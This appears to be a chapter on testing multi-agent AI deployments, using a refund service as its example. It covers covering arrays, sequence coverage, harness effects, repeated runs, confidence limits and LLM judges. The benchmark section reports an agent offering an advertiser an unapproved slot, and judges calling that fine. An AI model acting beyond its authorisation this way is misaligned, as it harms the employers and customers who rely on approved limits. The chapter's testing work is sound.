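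The same thing happens on a much larger scale. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei's web version of *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables, 75 of which had only two values. Engineers had written the tests carefully, for normal operation, faults and performance, but not with combinations in mind. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests covered every combination of values. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives the shares of individual combinations:

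| Combination | Share covered by the spacecraft tests |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 94.0% |
| Triples | 83.1% |
| 4-way | 66.8% |
| 5-way | 53.6% |

Two of these variables have six values each, so a pairwise array needs at least 36 rows, and probably not many more. Most of the 7,489 tests served other purposes, so they weren't wasted, but together they left 6% of the pairs untried. Coverage by the other conventionally designed test sets in NIST's list ranges from every pair and triple for an aircraft system to 12% of pairs for data-analytics software.

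NIST explains in its answers to common questions that combination coverage depends on the list of tests, not on the running program, so a team can calculate these figures before paying for any runs. With agents, however, the planned list may not match what runs. It may include "specialist C" when the provider has switched to something else, so the team should calculate the final figure from the configurations recorded in the logs.

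### What the last pairs cost

Greedy programs cover most pairs in the early tests, and later tests add fewer new pairs. Yang and colleagues ran two such programs, PICT and Jenny, on 100 randomly generated systems with 5 to 30 factors and 5 to 30 values per factor. Covering the last 10% of the pairs took about 40% of the tests.

Their own program, SeqTG, leaves the easy pairs to PICT and uses exact optimisation to choose each later test. When it kept 90% of PICT's tests and replaced the rest, it made the lists 1.5% shorter on average, in a median time of about 35 seconds. Keeping only 80% made them 2.9% shorter but took about an hour and a half. These small savings suggest that much of the long tail comes from the problem itself and not from inefficient searching. Two factors with 30 values each have 900 pairs, and each pair needs its own test whichever program is used. A team with a long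 tail may therefore gain more by checking whether it needs all 30 values than by using a better optimiser.

Stopping early is another option. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Covering Arrays*, show that if a team lets a small fraction *ε* of the factor sets stay incomplete, the number of rows it needs is at most

$$N \le v^t \ln\left(\frac{v^t}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The number of rows needed no longer depends on the number of factors. With three-valued factors and 5% of the factor pairs left incomplete, 47 rows are enough. For complete coverage of 1,000 such factors, the random-rows argument gives 131 rows.

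When each row means hundreds of agent runs, stopping at 95% of pairs saves a lot of testing. But the formula doesn't determine which pairs are left out, and one of them could be specialist C with the email tool. A team that stops at 95% should at least list the missing pairs and have someone read them.

### More strength where it matters

*Variable-strength* arrays let the team choose which factors to test more thoroughly. *Upper bounds on the sizes of variable strength covering arrays* (2019) explains that they specify exactly which sets of factors must be completely covered, whereas partial arrays specify only the proportion. Cohen and colleagues built this idea into AETG. The tester groups the most important factors, and the program covers that group at a higher strength, then uses those tests as the starting point for covering the rest.

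In the refund service, the obvious group to cover in triples is the specialist model, the prompt and the tool set, because together they determine who gets paid. Covering all their triples takes 27 rows. If the deployment grew to ten factors with three values each, 27 rows could still cover those triples and every pair among all ten factors.

Most pairs in such an array appear several times, alongside different values of the other settings, which is useful when an agent's behaviour varies. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (2022) studies arrays in which every combination must appear a set number of times, though repeating a combination this way isn't the same as running one configuration repeatedly.

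### Covering the order of events

A configuration is fixed before the run starts, but some failures depend on the order of events during the run. In the failure reports behind NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, the usual trigger was one event happening before another, though not necessarily immediately before.

Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues designed *sequence covering arrays* for this in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (2012). Each test puts all the events in some order. In an array of strength *t*, every possible order of any *t* events appears in at least one test, possibly with other events in between. Strength 2 takes two tests, a list and its reverse. At strength 3, covering ten events takes 14 tests out of 3,628,800 possible orders.

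Take four events in a refund case: the customer gives the order number, the customer asks for a replacement instead, the coordinator hands the case over, and the payment system goes down. They can happen in 24 orders. Six tests, adapted from an example by Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, cover every order of any three:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order number | outage | replacement | hand-off |
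| 2 | replacement | order number | hand-off | outage |
| 3 | replacement | outage | hand-off | order number |
| 4 | hand-off | order number | replacement | outage |
| 5 | hand-off | outage | replacement | order number |
| 6 | outage | order number | hand-off | replacement |

Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues used the method on a laptop system whose operators had to start it, open an application, run a scan and connect five devices by hand. These steps could be done in about 7,000 valid and meaningfully different orders, far too many to test manually. The team started with a 12-test array and adjusted the tests that contained impossible orders, such as scanning before opening the application. They found several errors that the order of two events alone could not explain.

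This method suits hand-offs between agents well, but while testers can decide when the simulated customer speaks and when the payment system fails, the coordinator decides when to hand over the case. In test 4, for example, it may wait for the order number, even though the plan puts the hand-off first. The case may also go back and forth twice, although the array is designed for events that each happen exactly once. The team therefore has to read the sequence of events from each run's log and count the sequences that actually occurred.

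## Do failures come from only a few settings acting together?

The nine-row array for the refund service is efficient if most failures depend on just one or two settings, but it will usually miss failures that depend on three or four. Researchers have counted how many settings it takes to cause failures in ordinary software, but for agents they have mostly measured something else that is easy to confuse with this count.

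### What the failure records show

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions must hold at once to trigger each failure. Their example is a microwave oven that fails when two conditions hold together, with the power on high and the timer at 20 minutes.

The best-known figures come from US recalls of medical devices that run software. For 109 recalls, the records had enough detail to identify the conditions that triggered the flaw. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of these flaws. Three needed more than two conditions, and the most any flaw needed was four. In bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues then examined 329 error reports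 from a large data system that NASA was building and also found no failure that needed more than six.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule: one or two factors cause most failures, three or more cause progressively fewer, and nearly all failures involve six or fewer. NIST says that testing pairs is not enough, although the rule is often cited in support of pairwise testing. It recommends covering 4-way to 6-way combinations, but does not guarantee that this will find every defect.

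All these counts describe failures that somebody noticed, reproduced and wrote up. The 97% applies only to the third of the recall database's 342 cases that had usable records. A fault that needs five conditions is harder to reproduce than one that needs two, and its record is probably vaguer, so failures in the other two-thirds may well need more conditions. The browser and server figures tend to overstate the number of conditions, because the researchers counted a condition when a report left it unclear whether it mattered.

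NASA's Remote Agent, an expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human help, looks more like an agent than the other older cases. Testing all pairs of its inputs found over 80% of the bugs in two classes of planning flaw, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces. So the 97% figure doesn't apply even to all conventional software.

Kuhn and colleagues' argument also requires two conditions: behaviour must not depend on complex sequences of events, and each variable must have a small set of distinct values. The refund service meets neither, because the order of hand-offs matters and customers write free text. When the second condition isn't met, tests can miss even faults triggered by a single variable. The software failure that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket was triggered by a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4 had reached. A covering array would have found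 it only if somebody had included such a velocity in the list of values.

*Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) offers an explanation for the rule. Its model is based on how many conditions the branches in program code depend on and what share of combinations testing has already tried, and it closely reproduces the recorded pattern. If the explanation is right, the rule should hold for an agent's harness, which is full of ordinary branches. There is much less reason to expect it to hold for the language model, which has nothing like an `if` statement that checks for prompt version 2 to decide whether a customer gets a refund.

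### Building all 26,256 versions of one program

Failure records leave out failures that nobody noticed. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by testing every configuration of JHipster, a program that generates web application code from a developer's choices, such as the database and login method. Two people spent four months building the test system, and 80 machines then ran it for four nights. Of the 26,256 configurations, 9,376 (35.70%) failed to compile or build.

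Six faults explained 99.1% of these failures. Five of them each required a combination of two settings, and the sixth required four: the MariaDB database, a single-piece application, no search engine and packaging with Docker. Because Halin and colleagues knew the result for every configuration, they could work out what smaller samples would have found.

| Sample | Configurations | Faults found, of 6 | Average for random samples of that size |
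|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' own choice | 12 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Every single setting | 8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Every pair | 41 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Every triple | 126 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Every 4-way combination | 374 | 6 | 5.6 |

The developers' twelve configurations all passed, although 36% of all configurations failed. Twelve picked at random would all pass only about once in 200 tries. But the developers ran their twelve after every change to the code, so they presumably fixed whatever broke there. A company that always tests its refund service on the same few configurations should likewise expect those few to work, but their passing will be weak evidence that the others do.

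Random samples did nearly as well as the pairwise one because most of the faults were common. MariaDB with the build tool Gradle broke 13% of all configurations, so almost any sample would include some of them. Pairwise testing helps more with rare pairs, such as the MongoDB database with social login, which appeared in only 128 configurations (0.5%). A random sample of 41 configurations has an 18% chance of including that pair, while a pairwise sample includes it by design.

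The number of settings needed to trigger a fault also doesn't reliably indicate how many users it affects. The four-setting fault broke 1,468 configurations, more than eleven times as many as the MongoDB pair, yet the pairwise sample missed it. The triple sample caught it. That wasn't guaranteed, but with 1 in 18 configurations affected, 126 tries were very unlikely to miss it.

This is strong evidence about one program in which a test gives a clear answer. A build normally fails every time or never, so one attempt per configuration was enough, although network trouble in the test system caused some false failures and the team reran 2,325 configurations. The mix of faults will differ elsewhere. Halin and colleagues found no fault that needed three settings, but such faults were the second largest group in a study of Linux bugs that they cite. Faults that needed two settings were the largest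 group in both studies.

### What changes an agent's results

Studies of agents have begun to vary several settings at once, but they mostly report average scores, not how many settings each failure needed.

The most thorough is by Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They gave a coding agent scientific tasks, such as estimating how far the light of a galaxy has shifted towards red, along with specialist models that could help. The agent had to pick a specialist and write the code to run it. Five factors varied:

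- the information the agent received, from nothing extra to a full recipe (four levels)
- whether it reasoned in writing and kept that reasoning in view (three)
- how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer (four)
- the time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the model, which was one of three sizes of the open-weight Qwen3.5

That makes 432 configurations. The team ran each one five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs in all. On the three tasks where the specialist was better than the agent's own model, the score was the share of that gap the agent closed. The effect of a factor is the difference in score between its best and worst levels, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs of one configuration.

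| Factor | DNA task | Galaxy task | RNA task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information was the most important factor on every task, and on the galaxy task it almost determined the outcome by itself. With the full recipe, every run that finished reproduced the specialist's score. Without it, between 66% and 92% of finished runs failed to do meaningfully better than a trivial guess, depending on the time limit and what other information the agent had. A team could find that weakness by testing each level of this one factor, without a covering array.

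The fourth task offered agents a specialist in astronomy questions that scored 67%, while the agent's own model could score 97% unaided. Agents still used the specialist in 99.8% of runs. Giving them the full recipe for running it lowered accuracy from about 71% to 62%, although more information helped on the other three tasks.

Raising the time limit from 5 minutes to 20 also affected the models differently. The large model's average score rose by 0.025, while the medium model's fell by 0.030 and the small model's by 0.067, on a scale where 1 means matching the specialist. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time helps only an agent that can use it, while a weaker one may spend it pursuing a bad approach.

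Some of that reversal comes from how runs were scored, though. A run that ran out of time got no score, so a longer limit can lower the average by letting weak runs finish. The small model's loss shrinks to 0.045 when the comparison includes only configurations that finished at least once under every limit, and it disappears when three finishes are required. When each task was analyzed separately, the joint effect of time and model was statistically significant only for RNA. The evidence is stronger for a joint effect of information and model, which was the largest joint effect on both the DNA and RNA tasks.

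The ranking of factors changed when the team repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, a model from another company. The time limit became the most important factor on all three tasks, with effects between 1.6 and 1.9. Someone who had tested only the Qwen models could reasonably have dropped the time limit from the list of factors.

In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished a task on some of its five runs but not on others, a share that ranged from 18% to 72% across the four tasks. Even among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained only 46% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 54%. Wiedmann and colleagues estimate that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each on average, and seven or eight for the galaxy task. Testing each configuration once,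 as was done for JHipster, would have given very unreliable results for this agent.

### One harness, opposite effects

The harness is also a factor, and its average effect can be close to zero even when its effect on a particular model is large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, giving 60,112 scored answers. One harness let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. Another added a second agent, running the same model, to criticise the first agent's answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate workers and combined their replies.

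Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the tool loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, too little to matter for most purposes. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. The averages for single models looked quite different:

| Model | Critic added | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
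| Mistral Large 2 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Opus got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better, a gap of 35.6 points between two models answering the same questions in the same harness. A company that had tested map-reduce only on Llama 4 would have wrongly expected it to help Opus. These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may also react differently.

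In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found differences of a similar size in ability. Five models answered general-assistant questions through a simple loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in the simple loop and 84% with the three-role team. The two smaller Claude models scored about 20 points higher with the team, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 6 and 2 points higher, which could be chance. Some of the Claude models' gain may come from the tools, since the simple loop had a web browser while the other two setups had web search and a text editor. Comparing those two setups with each other avoids this problem.

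A model also doesn't always do best in the harness its own developer made for it. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 656 cases, using both a shared harness and the one associated with each model's family. Many of the cases resembled the refund service's work, such as checking that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. Four models did 2 to 6 points better in their family's harness. The fifth, GLM-5.2, did 3 points worse, getting 37.7% of cases correct against 41.0% in the shared harness. The gaps are modest, but since one model did worse, a tester can't assume a "native" harness is the safe choice.

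*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) added a third factor, the way an agent reaches its tools. The study ran seven harnesses and five models, though not in every combination, on one job in a code repository. Some runs used command-line programs, and others used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to publish tools to agents. Forty of the 46 runs in the main experiment completed the job. Among completed runs, the harness that used the most input text typically used 20 times as much as the one that used the least. The effect of the interface varied widely. With the same harness and model, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as much text as the command line.

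An earlier version of the experiment also showed that a configuration's label can differ from what the agents do. Of 21 runs with MCP attached and other routes left open, only six used the MCP tools exclusively. Telling the agents in the prompt which interface to use made little difference, so the team had to remove the credentials for the other route.

### Two meanings of "interaction"

All of these studies report interactions, and so does the 2004 paper on software faults. They don't mean the same thing.

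In the fault studies, an interaction is a failure that occurs only when several conditions are present together. For example, the premature promise of a refund requires both specialist C and the email tool. In most of the agent studies, an interaction is an effect whose size or direction depends on another factor. The email tool might, for instance, increase failures more for specialist C than for specialist A.

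An effect of the second kind can exist without any failure of the first kind. Suppose these are the refund service's failure rates over very many runs:

| | Without email tool | With email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 1% | 2% |
| Specialist C | 10% | 20% |

The email tool adds 1 percentage point to specialist A's failure rate and 10 to specialist C's, which is a clear interaction. The interaction disappears when the effect is measured as a ratio, because the tool doubles the failure rate for both specialists. Failures also occur in all four combinations of specialist and tool setting, so no combination is necessary for a failure. The JHipster faults are different, because a configuration with MongoDB and social login fails to compile regardless of how the effect is measured.

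For agents, the number of settings a failure "needs" has to be defined. One workable definition is that a set of settings triggers a failure if the failure rate exceeds a tolerable limit whenever all of them are present, and no smaller set does the same. The count then depends on the limit. If the company tolerates failures in up to 15% of cases, the table contains a two-setting failure, specialist C with the email tool. At a limit of 5%, specialist C is enough by itself. At 0.5%, every configuration exceeds the limit, so the failures can't be attributed to any particular setting. An interaction count for agents therefore means little unless it is reported with the limit.

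An analysis of average effects can also obscure which settings a fault needs. Suppose the service always fails when specialist C, prompt version 2 and the email tool are combined, and only then. This happens in 3 of the 81 configurations. For each pair among those three settings, a third of the configurations containing it fail. An analysis that stops at pairs would show three moderate pair effects, but not that the failure needs all three settings. Wiedmann and colleagues stopped at pairs in their statistical model. Their reversal shows that testers can't assume the time limit's effect on one model holds for another, which is a good reason to test the two together, but it doesn't show that any failure needed exactly those two settings.

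### Agent failures that did need a combination

A few failures in these studies do look like the NIST kind, and some have a known cause.

The simplest fault came from a mistake by Alier Forment and colleagues. In a configuration file, they gave the MCP server's credential as a variable name, in a form that one harness didn't recognise, so the service refused every request. The fault occurred only when that harness was used with MCP. The run looked like an ordinary partial success, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the real problem.

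Starace ran into a defect in the software that connects programs to Anthropic's models. When a web-fetching tool returned a particular error code, the software couldn't read it and the request failed. The defect affected only the Claude models, and mostly in the two structured harnesses. Counting the affected runs as wrong answers halved the gap in average score between the best and worst harness for Opus on the harder questions, from 28 points with those runs excluded to 14.

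Much of the harm from map-reduce may have a similar explanation. Gringras found that the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the workers replied as if the question were open-ended. The agent that combined the replies then had to match them to options the workers had never seen. This problem occurs only when the map-reduce harness is used on a question with options. The cause isn't fully settled, because the same harness moved different models' results in opposite directions on the same questions.

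The best candidate for a three-setting failure is the harness qwen-code running GLM-5.2 with MCP. It failed all four times that Alier Forment and colleagues tried it, and was the only configuration in their study that never completed the job. However, qwen-code with GLM-5.2 succeeded through the command line, qwen-code with MCP succeeded with three other models, and GLM-5.2 with MCP succeeded in other harnesses. A pairwise array might easily include all three pairs without testing the three settings together. About one run in eight failed overall, so four failures in a row are unlikely to be chance. But nobody has found the cause, and because every run attempted the same job, the failure may also depend on something about that job.

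The credential, the connection defect and the lost answer options all involve how pieces of ordinary software pass information to one another. Kacker and Kuhn's explanation would lead us to expect failures there to depend on only a few conditions. A pairwise array, which needs few runs, is therefore a sensible first test of any deployment whose models, tools and harness an operator can swap. But it would be a mistake to quote the 97% from medical devices as the share of agent failures that testing pairs will catch.

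None of these studies gives a replacement figure, because none sorts its failures by the number of settings they needed. Their designs also limited how many settings a failure could be shown to need. Starace and Lin and colleagues varied the harness and the model, so apart from differences between tasks, their results could not show a failure that needed more than two settings. Alier Forment and colleagues varied three things, and their most complicated failure involves three.

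The gap is even wider for multi-agent systems. Wiedmann and colleagues left coordination between agents out of their experiment. Gringras and Starace included harnesses with several roles but ran the same model in every role. The refund service lets the operator choose different models for the coordinator and the specialist, but none of these studies tested such a combination.

Counting the settings behind each failure would not require a new method. For each configuration that fails too often, a team could isolate the cause as it would for a failed row of the nine-row array, but with enough reruns to see whether a change lowers the failure rate. For a single agent, much of the data already exists, since Wiedmann and colleagues have released their runs for all 432 configurations. For two agents with different models, somebody would first have to run the experiment.

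## How many runs does it take to call a configuration tested?

One run of row 6 in the nine-row array is enough to mark specialist C with the email tool as covered. If that configuration promises customers their money too early in one run out of ten, a single run will look fine nine times out of ten, and the team will mark a faulty pair of settings as covered.

Two runs can differ even when their coverage figures are the same. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes agents that called the same tools in the same order on repeated runs of a task but passed different values to them. In the refund service, one run might refund 50 and the next 500, and tool coverage would count both as a use of the refund tool.

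Software engineers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code, and they usually try to get rid of the flakiness. Bhardwaj argues that an agent's variation is part of the system being tested, so the tests have to measure it.

### The chance of seeing a failure

If a configuration fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, then one run passes with probability 1 − *p* and *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So

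$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure in } n \text{ runs}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Failure rate | 1 run | 10 runs | 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 299 |

For small failure rates, the last column is roughly 3 divided by *p*. A team that wants to catch failures affecting one customer in a thousand therefore needs about 3,000 runs of that configuration.

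### What clean runs rule out

The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate when nothing has gone wrong. Set the chance of *n* clean runs to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 30 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. If the true rate were any higher, 30 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 30 runs can't show that. After one clean run the limit is 95%, and a classical coverage tick can't establish more than that about an agent's failure rate.

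The limit applies only to what the team ran. Running one customer message 30 times tests how the service handles that message. To test how it handles real traffic, the team can instead run 30 messages drawn at random from that traffic.

The runs also have to be independent. Bhardwaj points out that some providers cache their responses to identical inputs, and thirty copies of one cached reply give no more information than one run. Providers may also update a model during the test, in which case the results come from a mixture of two systems.

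### Nine configurations at once

Running each of the array's nine rows 30 times takes 270 runs, or four and a half hours at a minute each. But each of the nine limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is higher. Suppose all nine configurations really fail in 10% of runs. Each has only a 4% chance of passing all 30 runs, but there is a 32% chance that at least one of them does. A team that approves every configuration with no observed failures would then approve it.

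The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the nine:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{9}\right)^{1/30} \approx 15.9\%$$

With this limit, the team can be 95% confident that all nine statements are true together, whichever configurations turn out to be clean.

The team can keep the 9.5% limit for every configuration, without the correction, if it decides beforehand to claim success only when all 270 runs are clean. For that claim to be wrong, a configuration with a higher failure rate would have to pass all 30 of its runs, which happens less than 5% of the time. But a single failure in any configuration rules out the whole claim, so most teams will want the corrected limit.

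| Limit wanted | Clean runs for one configuration | Clean runs for each of nine, corrected | Total for nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 50 | 450 |
| 5% | 59 | 102 | 918 |
| 1% | 299 | 517 | 4,653 |

The correction for testing nine configurations at once instead of one less than doubles the runs needed per configuration, while lowering the limit from 10% to 1% raises them tenfold. Adding the 20 kinds of refund message makes the array 60 rows long, so running each row 30 times would take 1,800 runs.

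### More configurations or more runs of each?

A team that can do about 270 runs could run the nine-row array 30 times, the 27-row array for triples 10 times, or all 81 configurations 3 times (243 runs). The table assumes that the failure occurs only when certain settings are present, that it then occurs in 10% of runs, and that every combination of settings is equally likely to be the cause.

| | 9 × 30 runs | 27 × 10 runs | 81 × 3 runs |
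|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a failure that needs two settings | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| ... three settings | 32% | 65% | 61% |
| ... all four settings | 11% | 22% | 27% |
| Limit for any one configuration after clean runs, uncorrected | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |

In all three plans, any given pair of settings appears in a ninth of the configurations, so it gets about 30 runs. Spreading the runs across more configurations barely reduces the chance of finding a failure caused by a pair of settings, and it roughly doubles the chance of seeing one that requires three settings together. But the team learns very little about any single configuration.

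Testing more configurations usually finds more faults than running each one more times. A company that wants to promise something about the two or three configurations its operators actually use should spend its runs on those. It can also do both, first running many configurations a few times each, then running the important ones many times.

Repeat runs are probably more useful on long tasks. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems by working through their menus. The agent ran each of six scenarios five times. Scenarios that needed one to three steps always ended the same way, while those that needed more than seven were less stable. Six scenarios is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because each step is another chance for the run to go differently. In the refund service, a case that the two agents pass back and forth probably needs more runs than a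 simple order look-up.

Repeated runs are also needed to tell whether two configurations differ. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on business software with two versions of its simulator. For Claude Sonnet 5, 12.9% of verdicts changed from one version to the other, but 9.5% changed between runs with the first version and 6.9% between runs with the second, so much of the apparent effect of changing the simulator may be run-to-run variation.

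### Pass, fail or not enough evidence

So far every run has been clean. Real configurations fail sometimes, and the company has to decide whether they fail too often.

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, gives one of three verdicts. The team sets a threshold, which is the lowest pass rate it will accept, and runs the configuration a fixed number of times. AgentAssay then uses the Wilson method to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate. The configuration passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

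With a threshold of 85%, a configuration that passes 90% of its runs gives these results:

| Passed | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

An ordinary test report would have marked all three as passes, since 90% is more than 85%. The inconclusive verdict is better, but a team that gets one can't keep adding ten runs at a time until it changes to a pass, because each extra check is another chance for a lucky streak to produce a pass.

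Sequential testing allows for those repeated looks. AgentAssay uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald devised, which compares two possibilities after every run. Say the team wants to distinguish a 90% pass rate, which is acceptable, from 80%, which isn't. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good configuration and a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad one. The calculation then works like a running score:

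- start at 0
- add 1 for every pass and subtract about 5.9 for every failure
- stop with a pass at about +19, or with a fail at about −25

A configuration that never fails reaches a pass after 20 runs, and one early failure raises that to 26. Five failures in a row at the start produce a fail. If the true pass rate is exactly 90% or 80%, Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs about 100. Rates between those two take longer because the score doesn't move steadily toward a pass or a fail.

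In Bhardwaj's experiment, sequential testing needed 22 runs where the fixed plan used 100. All of those runs passed, so 22 is a best case. For a service that pays out money, wrongly passing a bad configuration is probably the worse mistake, so the company might want to swap the 5% and 10% error limits. A clean configuration would then need 25 runs instead of 20.

### How consistent are agents now?

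This matters because agents often get different results when they repeat the same task. On 42% of tasks, the last section's coding agent finished the task in some of its five runs but not in others, and newer benchmarks show similar results.

Two common measures are *pass@k*, the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in *k* runs, and *pass^k*, the share it completes every time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working day in a simulated company, with other models playing their coworkers. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Over three runs, it passed 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time.

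If every task had the same 68% chance of success, the agent would have passed about 97% of them at least once and 32% every time. The real figures are closer together, so the chance of success must vary between tasks. The agent did some tasks dependably and others hardly ever, and it passed about a third on some runs but failed them on others. One of these inconsistent tasks was to rearrange a television schedule. The agent did everything right on one run, but on the other two it offered an advertiser a new slot that the sales manager hadn't approved. Half of the inconsistent tasks had a failed run in which the agent did something it was not supposed to do. A team that ran the television task only once could have recorded a pass.

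Three runs also miss a lot of inconsistency. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing it three times in a row, so some of the 50% are less dependable than they look.

Agents with similar average success rates can differ in how consistently they succeed. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, reports success rates of 58.9% for qwen3.7-max and 59.4% for gemini-3.5-flash, but qwen3.7-max passed 50.7% of tasks on all three runs and gemini-3.5-flash passed 42.5%. Consistency can also vary with task difficulty. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran one configuration three times on planning and scheduling problems. The configuration solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once and 7 on every run, compared with 11 and 1 of the 34 hard tasks.

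Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from success. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of which simulates airline customer service, refunds included. If an agent passes a share *p̂* of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it passes all five runs or fails all five. It scores 0.36 if it passes four and 0.04 if it passes three. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, shows average scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so agents at ordinary settings may well be less consistent. They also found that newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall.

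The consistency score counts failing every time as consistent, so the least accurate of the 15 agents, which got 16.7% of tasks right, scored 0.80, higher than most. With only five runs, the score also overstates an erratic agent's consistency. An agent that passes exactly half the time will average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree. Pass^k is more useful for a company deciding whether to trust the refund service.

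### When the judge makes mistakes

Every number above is based on the assumption that the oracle, the person or program that decides whether a run failed, is correct. A language model used as the oracle will miss some failures and flag some good runs as failures.

Say the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the share of runs it flags is

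$$f = 0.80\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.75\,p$$

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relationship to convert a tolerable failure rate into a tolerable flag rate. A company that accepts a 5% failure rate should expect this judge to flag 8.75% of runs.

If the judge flags none of 30 runs, the flag rate is at most 9.5%, and solving for *p* gives a failure rate of at most 6.0%. This limit is lower than with a perfect judge because even a flawless agent would get 30 clean verdicts from this judge only 21% of the time, so getting them is stronger evidence of a low failure rate. But this depends entirely on the 5% false-alarm rate holding for this configuration. If the judge raises no false alarms here, only its misses matter, and the limit is 9.5% divided by 0.8, or 11.9%. That is the safer figure to report. It is also the right one if a person checks every flagged run and finds no real failure,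 which is an easy way to remove the effect of false alarms.

The judge's 80% detection rate also has to be estimated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from a set of answers that people have also graded. If the judge missed 10 of 50 known failures, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 33%, which raises the limit from 11.9% to 14.2%. Overall accuracy can't replace this check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when the agent is usually right. For example, if 95% of runs are good, a judge that passes every run is 95% accurate but detects no failures.

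Judges can catch far fewer than 80% of failures. Barres and colleagues gave their main judge a detailed checklist for each task, and it agreed with human reviewers on 142 of 150 runs. The other eight were failures that it passed. They also asked five models to grade runs without the checklists, and four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the main judge had failed. With judges like those four, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25% to 43% after 30 clean verdicts, depending on the judge.

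Extra runs can make up for a judge's misses only if the misses are random. In the television case, the models without checklists read the two bad runs a total of 30 times and approved them every time, often describing the unauthorised offer and calling it fine. A judge that treats it as acceptable for the refund service to promise money before the payment goes through will pass that failure however many runs the team adds. The team therefore needs to test its judge on known examples of each kind of failure it cares about, and to treat any kind the judge never catches as untested.

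## Can the links between agents be covered?

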